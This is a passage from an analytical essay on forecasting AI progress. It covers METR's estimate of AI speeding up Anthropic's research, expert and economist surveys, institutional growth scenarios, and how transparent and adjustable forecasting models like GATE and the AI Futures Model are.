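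If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. This fits the public version of an August document, in which Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi.

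Other explanations could account for part of the speed-up. Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Their finding and METR's can both be true, because METR ruled out only training compute, and Anthropic could still have spent more on experiments or staff. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

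The earlier calculation of software progress supports that warning. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year before October 2025 and 1.9 times as many afterwards, while compute kept growing 3.75-fold a year. Software efficiency would then have to grow more than 20-fold a year, twice the highest estimate in the table, instead of 2.7-fold. Either Anthropic's software has improved extraordinarily fast, or gaining an index point now takes less effective compute than it used to.

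Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

If the twelvefold gain for individuals is accurate, the company as a whole would still speed up by less. In Kwa's model, twelve times as much labour on each remaining task makes research only about 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast, because experiments still need compute. METR's overall estimate is close to that range, so it and the twelvefold figure could both be right.

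Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

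For the models, the assessment is best treated as a measure of how much AI currently boosts research. It does not establish whether returns to research, r, exceed 1. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further progress within a year, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

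Naam's main evidence against rapid forecasts is data from other companies' internal work. In September and November, OpenAI published data on how often AI completed its researchers' tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Naam uses these data to derive 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

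The capability index projects horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because a specialist may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR timed. The messiness of real work would then explain the remaining factor of three or four.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings, so it would delay a given real-world horizon by 15 months at METR's fastest rate and by 2.7 years at its slowest. If the gap is widening, the assumed growth rate is also too high, and the delay grows the further ahead the forecast runs.

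Naam concludes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. The data are still valuable because they describe the work that the models are meant to forecast, while METR's tasks are a proxy for it.

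### How earlier forecasts have fared

Older forecasts can show whether mistakes came from the inputs or the equations, but most of their target dates are still in the future. For those forecasts, the table gives the later revision instead of an outcome.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome or revision | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Futures (2017): near-complete language processing | about 2050 | Largely achieved by 2023 | Growth rate, and probably the equations |
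| Bio Anchors (2020): transformative AI | 2050 (median) | Not yet due | – |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023): AGI | 2040 | Late 2020s or early 2030s | Inputs |
| AI 2027 timelines model (2025): superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | Mostly equations |

The 2017 forecast for language was the most clearly wrong. By 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, chatbots could do most of what a score of 10 requires, including conversation on unfamiliar topics. In the logistic reconstruction, rising from a score of 2 in 2015 to 9 in 2023 takes growth of about 45% a year, compared with the 10% that fits the published date.

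A better growth rate would have corrected that date, but the module would still treat language, reasoning and vision as separate technologies that mature at their own speeds, whereas large language models improved several of these abilities together. The 2040 date for computer vision is harder to judge because the description requires vision that is hard to fool, and Scott and colleagues specified no test for this.

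Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 and Davidson's 2040 come from models with different equations and different inputs, so the ten-year gap can't be attributed to either difference alone. The later revision of the Full Takeoff Model shows the effect of inputs more clearly, because it kept the same equations and its AGI forecast still moved about a decade earlier. In the AI 2027 timelines model, most of the shift to a later forecast came from changes to the equations.

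Early verdicts on *AI 2027* also proved unreliable. In August 2025, LessWrong users in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with the scenario's published graph, which showed four hours by the end of the year. One commenter considered the result strong evidence against a faster-than-exponential curve. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, a few months later than the graph showed. In the meantime, METR had raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon, and the AI Futures Project had found the error in its graph.

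Whether AI progress appears ahead of or behind the original scenario still depends on the measure. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates real-world task lengths more than a hundredfold. thezvi considers the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, and notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A forecaster could adjust a parameter to match one of these measures and still be wrong about the others.

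None of these records covers the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. At Anthropic, people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, so even the newest data come from before the stage at which AI would do all the research. Forecasts therefore still rely on assumptions about how research taste grows beyond that of the best humans, the returns to fully automated research, and any upper limit on intelligence. A more precise doubling time for today's AI would help to estimate when AI might reach human level, but not how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

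## Surveys and economic outlooks: growth rates set by judgement

Forecasters who distrust the models can rely on people's judgement instead. In some surveys, respondents estimate when AI will reach a given level, and in others they estimate how fast the economy will grow. Economic institutions often write scenarios in which AI adds an assumed amount to productivity. In each case, people supply a number that GATE or the AI Futures Model would calculate.

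### Five groups and three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3% of the invited experts finished it. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but just two of them are in the sample.

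Respondents first forecast growth given everything they believed about AI and the economy. They then made separate forecasts for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant and could do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
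- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers compress years of work into months or days.

In the rapid scenario, AI exceeds human level at many tasks but falls short of superintelligence. The scenario descriptions also stop at 2030, so each respondent had to imagine what AI would become by 2050.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. The next table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth, with the two groups of AI professionals combined as "AI experts".

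| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecast of 2.5% is slightly above the 2.4% average for 2021 to 2025, though most official and private forecasts are around 2%.

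Karger and colleagues report that the economists' median for growth in the rapid scenario is 3.5% in the late 2040s. In their abstract, they give "around 4%" for experts in general, which fits the three expert groups' medians of 3.5%, 4.0% and 5.3%.

The 14% is partly a forecast of other people's opinions, because respondents estimated which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the survey, had trouble with similar wording in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had reported a 23% probability of rapid progress. After criticism from titotal, it changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could answer 23% if they expected that share of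 the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

### One percentage point over 25 years

The economists forecast that the rapid scenario would add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth in the late 2020s and one point in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues assume that growth changes steadily between the two periods. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, puts the resulting economy at $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion it would otherwise be.

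A full extra point in every year would give

(1.035/1.025)²⁵ ≈ 1.27

or 27%. If it lasted 75 years, the economy would be about twice as large, so the same assumption matters much more in a model that runs to 2100. The AI experts' forecasts, calculated in the same way as the economists', make the economy roughly 50% larger in 2050.

A median growth rate can also hide a small chance of a very different outcome. Weighting the economists' median forecasts for the late 2020s by the probability of each of the three scenarios gives an average of 2.5%. If growth in the rapid scenario were 30% instead of 3.3%, the average would rise to 6.2%, but the overall median would hardly change. Few of the economists had growth anywhere near 30% in mind. Even in the rapid scenario, their median estimate of the 90th percentile was 5.5% for the late 2020s and 7% for the late 2040s.

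### The distance from explosive growth

No group came close to the tenfold increase in growth, to around 30% a year, that Davidson discussed in 2021. At 30%, the economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with every 20 years at 3.5%. The low end of GATE's range for the world economy, about 6%, is close to the AI experts' 5.3%.

Karger and colleagues summarise the case for explosive growth in their survey. Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, had earlier reviewed the models with Korinek. They found that growth can become hyperbolic if AI automates both production and research. In a separate review, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. They accepted that regulation, physical limits or difficulty in controlling AI could prevent such growth.

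In their written answers, economists most often attributed their low forecasts to the time it takes to put a technology to use. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Some expected ageing populations, trade wars or lower immigration to cancel part of the gain, and others pointed to the years needed to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

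The argument from delay is stronger for 2030 than for 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI has its new abilities by 2030, yet the economists' median forecast rises by only 0.2 points between 2030 and 2050. The economists must expect either a very long delay or lasting obstacles. A modeller could reply that AI able to do research and run factories would also help firms adopt it faster than they adopted electricity.

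Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much AI can do. Explosive growth usually requires AI to do nearly all tasks, including research, while the rapid scenario requires it to surpass people at most of them. If the remaining tasks are weak links, as Jones argues, growth could be 3.5% with most tasks automated and much faster once AI can do the rest.

The survey's design may also have kept the forecasts low. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data the survey displayed prominently. They add that their sample may not include the people in the AI industry who expect the fastest progress. When they combined individual forecasts into a single distribution, they capped growth at 10%, so forecasts of 12% and 30% look the same in it. The cap does not affect the medians in the table.

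Real interest rates are another measure of beliefs about growth, because they should rise before extremely fast growth arrives if investors expect it. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), finds little sign of this in current rates. Investors seem to agree with the economists for now, though they could be wrong too.

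### Beliefs without a mechanism

Forecasters could disagree about growth because they expect AI to develop differently or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about how AI will develop. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts. About 84% came from forecasters' own uncertainty. Differences in expected growth within the same scenario accounted for 16%, and differences in the probabilities of the scenarios for only 0.3%, so, on these figures, nearly all the disagreement between forecasters is about AI's economic effects.

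The result is less secure for very advanced AI, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit on AI capabilities. One economist might imagine AI that barely qualifies for the scenario, while another imagines superintelligence by 2035. If they forecast different growth rates, the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect is small, since the written answers suggest respondents understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

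A survey of this kind is good evidence of what people believe and how much they disagree, but it cannot show how the economy would produce the growth they forecast. Economists mention slow adoption, for example, but nobody can halve the delay and recalculate their median forecast. A GATE user can change the substitution parameter ρ and see the effect, even if GATE's equations are wrong.

### Two questions about human-level AI

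AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about arrival dates since 2016. Its main milestone, high-level machine intelligence, is a higher bar than human-level AI because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A second question asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the same test for an occupation. The table shows the years by which respondents, taken together, gave each milestone a 50% chance.

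| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from 2,778 researchers. Korzekwa and co-authors also report that the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the results of the newest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

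Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in the newest survey it is 56 years later. That gap is about three times the amount by which the date for every task moved between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, a period that included the release of GPT-4.

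AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so few respondents could have noticed the contradiction. The question with the later date asks when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them, yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes that date to the time needed for economic deployment. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected people to keep AI out of at least one job. Some may have answered about use rather than ability. Portfolio reports that the newest survey's researchers still cannot fully explain the difference, though the definitions and wording may contribute.

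AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the newest survey, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of them. It recruited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Frontier AI companies now publish less there, so their researchers are probably under-represented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

Forecasts for nearer dates can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in spring 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, before the survey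 closed. If Naam's figure of four hours for that model is right, AI had passed all three groups' year-end forecasts within three weeks of the survey opening.

### Questions about the step beyond

Far fewer surveys cover what happens after human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked about it directly, and their median respondent gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of its arrival. More recent questions tend to be about the pace of research.

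The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The report does not specify which group gave this figure, but it was presumably the superforecasters, since the experts' estimate was already higher.

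Progress would have to triple in speed to meet that condition. METR estimates that it has about doubled at Anthropic, so one company may already be partway to the threefold increase. A threefold speed-up that lasted two years would still be weak evidence about superintelligence, which depends on whether the acceleration continues.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews that asked 103 AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. The poll defined superintelligence as AI considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6% of respondents thought it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% thought it might take more than 25.

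The poll's respondents expected human-level AI much earlier than those in the AI Impacts survey. Two-thirds said that AI able to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks already existed or would arrive within five years. The poll's definition is weaker, because AI doesn't have to do every task or do it more cheaply than people, and the answers were collected almost two years later. With only 103 respondents, each percentage could be several points off.

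The poll's most useful result is that about 26% of respondents thought AI could already improve itself recursively, over four times the share who thought superintelligence existed. Many of these researchers evidently expect a period in which AI improves itself but is not yet superintelligent, though the poll does not show how long they think it will last.

### Scenarios from economic institutions

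International institutions need growth rates for whole economies, and they usually choose them from past experience. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), part of its June outlook, starts with world productivity growth of 0.8% a year. It then adds one of three amounts in every year from 2026 to 2039:

- 0.6 percentage points, the midpoint of published estimates
- 1 point, in line with the more optimistic estimates
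- about 1.9 points, which raises productivity growth to 2.7%, the strongest ten-year rate in the historical record

A standard production equation passes the extra productivity directly into output. After 14 years, world output is about 9%, 15% or 30% higher, depending on the scenario. The World Bank leaves out the speed of adoption, the investment that AI requires and changes in employment, and it assumes the same gains for poor countries as for rich ones. It therefore describes the scenarios as illustrative upper bounds.

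The World Bank's growth scenarios are upper bounds only if AI resembles earlier technologies. The Bank does not specify what AI can do in any of them, and the highest growth rate comes from a decade in which people did all the research. The published estimates behind the other two scenarios mostly treat AI as a one-time boost spread over about ten years, not as something that speeds up its own development.

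Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* looks further ahead, running four scenarios to 2060 through the company's model of the world economy. The scenarios differ in how fast firms adopt AI, how much productivity rises and how well labour markets adjust. In the best case, Breakthrough, output in the G7 countries is 8% higher in 2060, a gain of only about 0.2 percentage points a year over 34 years. In Disappointment, where AI fails to deliver what financial markets already expect, output is 4% lower.

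The IMF took the opposite approach and fixed AI's abilities in advance. At a workshop in December 2025, about 50 participants assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. They then compared slow and uneven adoption with "runaway diffusion" over five years. Barhoumi and colleagues report stronger growth and more job losses under runaway diffusion, but do not give growth rates.

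| Fastest scenario | Assumption about AI | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Repeats the best past decade for productivity | 1.9 points (world) |
| Oxford Economics | Rapid adoption in flexible labour markets | about 0.2 points (G7) |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks | No figure |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 1 point by the late 2040s (US) |

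None of the three institutional outlooks specifies AI beyond human level. The World Bank has the largest increase in the table but makes no assumption about AI's abilities, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to how advanced an AI each group had in mind. If a user of the World Bank's figures came to expect superintelligence in 2035, they could change only the growth rate itself.

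## Showing users the assumptions or giving them one number

Anyone who disagrees with the World Bank's outlook can put in another growth rate and redo the calculation. The four AI models described earlier have far more settings, and their developers had to decide how many to publish and how many to let users change. A forecaster can publish the whole model and invite readers to adjust it, or publish one date or a narrow range and give the workings less prominence.

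### What users can see and change

The table compares what the developers of each model disclose about its treatment of AI.

| | International Futures | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Both multipliers at 1 | Davidson's estimates | Central estimates, with low and high sets | Separate settings for Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| Controls | Two multipliers | The model's parameters | Most parameters, within set ranges | Five main sliders and an advanced menu |
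| Equations | Described in words, with key formulas missing | Interactive mathematical description | Technical paper | Explanation on the website |
| Software | Open source | Public code repository | Solution method published | Runs on the group's server |
| Range of results | Four scenarios without probabilities | Monte Carlo simulation | Saved runs that users can compare | Monte Carlo simulation |
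| Ceiling | Machine IQ of about 200, or 350 in one scenario | All cognitive tasks | All tasks, with adjustable limits on hardware and software | An upper limit on intelligence |

International Futures discloses the least. Its software is open source, but the 2017 report omits the growth rates and the formula for machine IQ, so readers cannot tell exactly what the two multipliers change. The website for the Full Takeoff Model discloses much more. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a simulation of 10,000 runs and a second one with more aggressive assumptions about the compute needed for full automation. It also ranks the parameters by importance, although Epoch AI calls this analysis superficial.

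*GATE* gives a reason for almost every default, and users can learn more from the reasons than from the ranges. One parameter sets how strongly research spending speeds up hardware progress. Epoch AI gets its default of 0.14 by taking an estimate of 0.4 for the chess engine Stockfish and multiplying it by 0.35 to convert money into research labour. A user who saw only a slider set to 0.14 would not know that the forecast for computer chips depends partly on data from a chess program.

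Published reasoning also lets readers find mistakes. To set the ceiling on hardware, Epoch AI starts from a physical limit of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for calculations with 4-bit numbers. It converts this to 3 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers, which need more energy, but then uses the 4-bit figure. The chip that sets the model's starting point reaches its stated speed with 16-bit numbers. If the ceiling were also for 16-bit numbers, hardware could improve about 10,000-fold instead of 100,000-fold. The lower ceiling is within the range users can enter, so a reader who spots the problem can correct it and rerun the model.

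The paper also contains simpler errors. Its table for software research lists a default of 0.0625 and a minimum of 0.14, which are evidently swapped. It gives the maximum gain in software efficiency as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. The paper allows this maximum to range from 50 to 10⁸, while the website's documentation allows 100 to 10¹². Someone relying on the paper and someone relying on the website could therefore explore quite different futures, each believing they had covered the plausible range.

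### Assumptions without a slider

Users of an adjustable model may not realise that they cannot control all of it. GATE lets users set ρ, which determines how easily work on one task replaces work on another, but only up to −0.2. That value corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.83. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set this elasticity at 1 when they calculated how automation could make growth explosive. GATE users cannot enter that assumption, so they cannot use the sliders to find out how much of the disagreement it explains.

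Other parts of GATE have no setting. AI always automates tasks in order from easiest to hardest, and economic incentives can change only the timing. Workers who lose a task to AI either move freely to other tasks or leave the workforce for good, because the model has no option for slow retraining. It also doesn't calculate wages, prices or interest rates, so users can't compare these with market data. *GATE* acknowledges that testing different parameter values cannot fully address these structural simplifications.

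The AI Futures Model gives users more choice over its structure. They can make time horizons grow exponentially, or faster or slower than that, and switch some features off. But the company in the model divides its compute between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed proportions. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a reader asked why the company doesn't choose the best division. A developer replied that the team had expected other questions to affect the results more, and that "best" was hard to define. If the goal were the most capable model by the end of the year, for example, the company would use all its compute for experiments until a certain day, and all of it for training after that.

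A slider also cannot reveal a coding error like the one in the *AI 2027* timelines model. For that, outsiders need the code itself.

### What users learn by changing a setting

The strongest argument for adjustable models is that users can test a belief instead of only objecting to a date. One reader noticed that changing how quickly time horizons accelerate in the AI Futures Model also changed the time between automated coding and superintelligence, which was 2.7 years at one setting and more than four at another. This was odd because time horizons are supposed to matter only until AI automates coding.

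A developer suspected that the length of the transition depended only on when it started. If automated coding arrives later, compute is growing more slowly by then, so the transition takes longer. To test this, the developer tried several other changes that delayed automated coding by the same amount. If the suspicion was right, each would produce a transition of the same length.

| Change to the settings | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Time between them |
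|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon growth accelerates very little | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present horizon doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Maximum required horizon and weaker acceleration | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| The same, with a 6-month doubling time | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

The prediction held. The developer then realised that delaying the automated coder also changes how quickly coding automation spreads in the model, which could explain part of the effect. The developer had learned from the sliders that the length of the transition depends on the starting date, but separating the two causes would have taken more work. A published date for superintelligence would not have prompted the developer to ask about the causes.

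Adjustable settings can also help people find the source of a disagreement. One reader thought that even a required time horizon of three years, let alone 125 years, was far more than an automated coder would need. One of the model's developers agreed that 125 years was too long and had used a lower value in his own version, while another said a requirement of about 130 years might be reasonable. The gap between three and 125 years is about 5.4 doublings, or two and a half years of progress if each doubling takes five and a half months. Forecasters who published only their dates could argue for a long time without finding that this number caused much of the difference.

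### Too many parameters

The reader who raised these questions also complained that the number of parameters was "a bit overwhelming" and that users had to trust whoever had estimated them. The equations were hidden in drop-down menus, and the reader couldn't find a list of all the equations or variables in one place. Asking a language model for a summary helped, but some terms remained undefined. The reader felt reasonably confident about how the model worked only after talking to two of its developers for about an hour.

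A developer replied that some parameters matter much more than others. The website has a basic sensitivity analysis, and its five main sliders control the parameters that most affect when automated coding arrives and how fast the transition happens. The developer also offered to put every equation and symbol into one large table, but noted that people disagree widely about the best format.

Five sliders are easier to use than 33 parameters, but users still have to trust the other 28 values and the developers' judgement that these matter less. This reader was already collecting data on how time horizons relate to research speed, which is far more preparation than most users have. Disclosure mainly helps everyone else indirectly, by letting specialists examine the model on their behalf. METR's eight-parameter model is useful because a non-specialist can follow more of it.

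Letting users adjust the assumptions freely also makes it easy for them to get the answer they already wanted. Scott and colleagues describe their multipliers as a way to match the forecast to users' own expectations. A user who expects general AI in 2030 can raise the growth rate until the model gives 2030, without learning anything about whether 2030 is likely. The risk is smaller if the parameter describes something observable, such as the current doubling time of time horizons, because other people can check the value. A website could reduce the risk further by asking users to choose all their settings before it displays a date.

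Developers face the same temptation even if they publish only a single number, and readers then cannot see which settings the developers chose or how other settings would change the date.

### Late 2030 or mid-2032

In Lifland's forecast of December 2025, the AI Futures Model with his parameters gave late 2030 as the median date for an automated coder, but his own median was mid-2032. The table compares the model's results with his judgement, as published by the AI Futures Project and summarised by the reader quoted above.

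| | Model | Lifland's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 1 year of an automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Chance within 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median time from automated coder to superintelligence | about 5 years | 2 years |

Lifland said he chose the later date mainly because the model could contain undiscovered mistakes and because it leaves out possible shortages of training data. He had added time to the *AI 2027* model's date out of the same caution, and he later thought his own date looked more accurate than the model's. This time he allowed less for mistakes because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

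The late 2030 date comes from a calculation, so anyone who uses the same settings should get about the same date and can find out what would change it. But it makes no allowance for the model being wrong. Mid-2032 is a better guide to what Lifland believed, and it accounts for problems he could not put into an equation. Nobody else can recalculate it, because he does not say how much of the extra year and a half comes from each of his reasons.

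The reasons make the second number more useful because readers can adjust it, whereas with only "mid-2032" they would have to accept or reject the whole date. Someone who expects AI-generated data to prevent a shortage of training data can discount that part of the delay and keep the allowance for mistakes. If a new study showed that training data was not a constraint, readers would also know that Lifland's date should move earlier.

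He adjusted the transition in the other direction, expecting it to be faster than the model predicted, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Medians do not strictly add up, but a rough sum puts superintelligence in late 2035 using the model's estimates and in mid-2034 using his. He expected automated coding later than the model predicted, but superintelligence somewhat earlier. A single date for superintelligence would have hidden both adjustments, which partly cancel out.

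Kokotajlo's forecast is a more extreme case. He kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, giving a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. His reasons included general caution, which favoured later dates, and private information, which favoured earlier ones. Readers could not examine the private information or tell from the unchanged median that he had adjusted the forecast.

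#### Decisions that need a date

Some decisions do require a single date. Suppose that a government wants a safety measure in place before the automated coder arrives. Each year without the measure after AI arrives costs a, and each year that the measure stands ready too early costs b. The total expected cost is lowest if the government picks the date d for which

P(AI arrives before d) = b/(a + b)

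If being late is as bad as being early, the best date is the median, which is mid-2032 on Lifland's forecast. If being late is nine times as bad, the best date is his 10th percentile, in mid-2027. If being early is nine times as bad, it is 2085. The government needs one date but cannot work it out from a forecaster's median alone, so the forecaster has to supply the whole distribution or know what the decision is for.

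The AI Futures Project's home page now displays the team's probability distributions for the full automation of software engineering, next to a link to the adjustable model. Most visitors can use the distributions, and specialists can examine the model's equations.

### An older dispute about climate models

Economists have argued over the same choice for much longer in climate policy. Some of their models link emissions to temperature and temperature to economic damage to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010, a US government working group ran three such models and published four values for that year's emissions, of about $5, $21, $35 and $65. The first three are averages that differ only in the discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts than present harm. Lowering the rate from 5% to 2.5% raised the cost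 about sevenfold. The fourth value represents unusually severe damage.

In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck concluded that we learn "very little" from the models. He argued that modellers choose influential inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily, and that their equations for damage at high temperatures have no basis in theory or data, so the models give a false impression of knowledge and precision. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), he added that Monte Carlo simulations do not solve the problem, because drawing the parameters of a relationship from a probability distribution adds no knowledge if nobody knows what the relationship is.

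His criticism applies at least as strongly to AI beyond human level. Climate modellers can compare the physical parts of their models with temperature records, but the AI Futures Model depends on how quickly research taste improves beyond that of the best humans, which no one has observed. A Monte Carlo simulation turns guesses about this into a percentage that looks like a measurement, such as a 26% chance of a transition within a year.

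In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017), John Weyant, an energy modeller at Stanford, defended the models. He pointed out that they range from detailed models of energy systems to very simplified models that weigh costs against benefits, and that Pindyck's objections mainly concern the simplified ones. Weyant had long argued that modelling should provide insight rather than exact numbers. A model can show which assumptions matter and how they interact even if its central estimate is unreliable. Epoch AI makes much the same case for GATE.

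In *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017), Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock accepted that the models had serious weaknesses but favoured improving them over abandoning them, because regulators need a number to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules. A regulator who uses no estimate in effect values the damage at zero. A US appeals court objected to this in 2007, ruling that the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero". Leaving AI out of a long-range model similarly amounts to assuming that it will have no effect.

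Pindyck preferred a simpler approach, in which experts estimate the chance of a catastrophic outcome and how much emissions would have to fall to prevent it. This makes it obvious that the numbers are opinions. But for AI, expert opinion is not clearly more reliable than the models. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers expected machines to master every occupation decades after they mastered every task, even though occupations consist of tasks. Anyone who builds a model at least has to make its assumptions consistent with one another.

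#### Unwarranted certainty

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), the economist Charles Manski argues that researchers often report single figures that their evidence cannot support. One of his examples is the official prediction in 2010 that the main US health reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The prediction had no range, although it depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would react. Manski says the usual excuse is that politicians will only listen to a single figure. President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist that ranges were for cattle. Manski replies that people cope with uncertain forecasts elsewhere, and that the Bank of England has published ranges for inflation for many years.

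A range can also make readers too certain if it leaves out the main source of doubt. The faster-growing version of the *AI 2027* timelines model originally used one fixed rate for how quickly time-horizon doublings got shorter, although the forecast date depended heavily on that rate.

In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues recommend that modellers test all uncertain assumptions together, explain whose interests shaped the model and admit what they don't know. They also warn against adding too much detail. A model that is too simple leaves out important processes, but each new parameter adds to the uncertainty. On this view, publishing all 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model is better than hiding them, but a smaller model that gives almost the same result may be better still.

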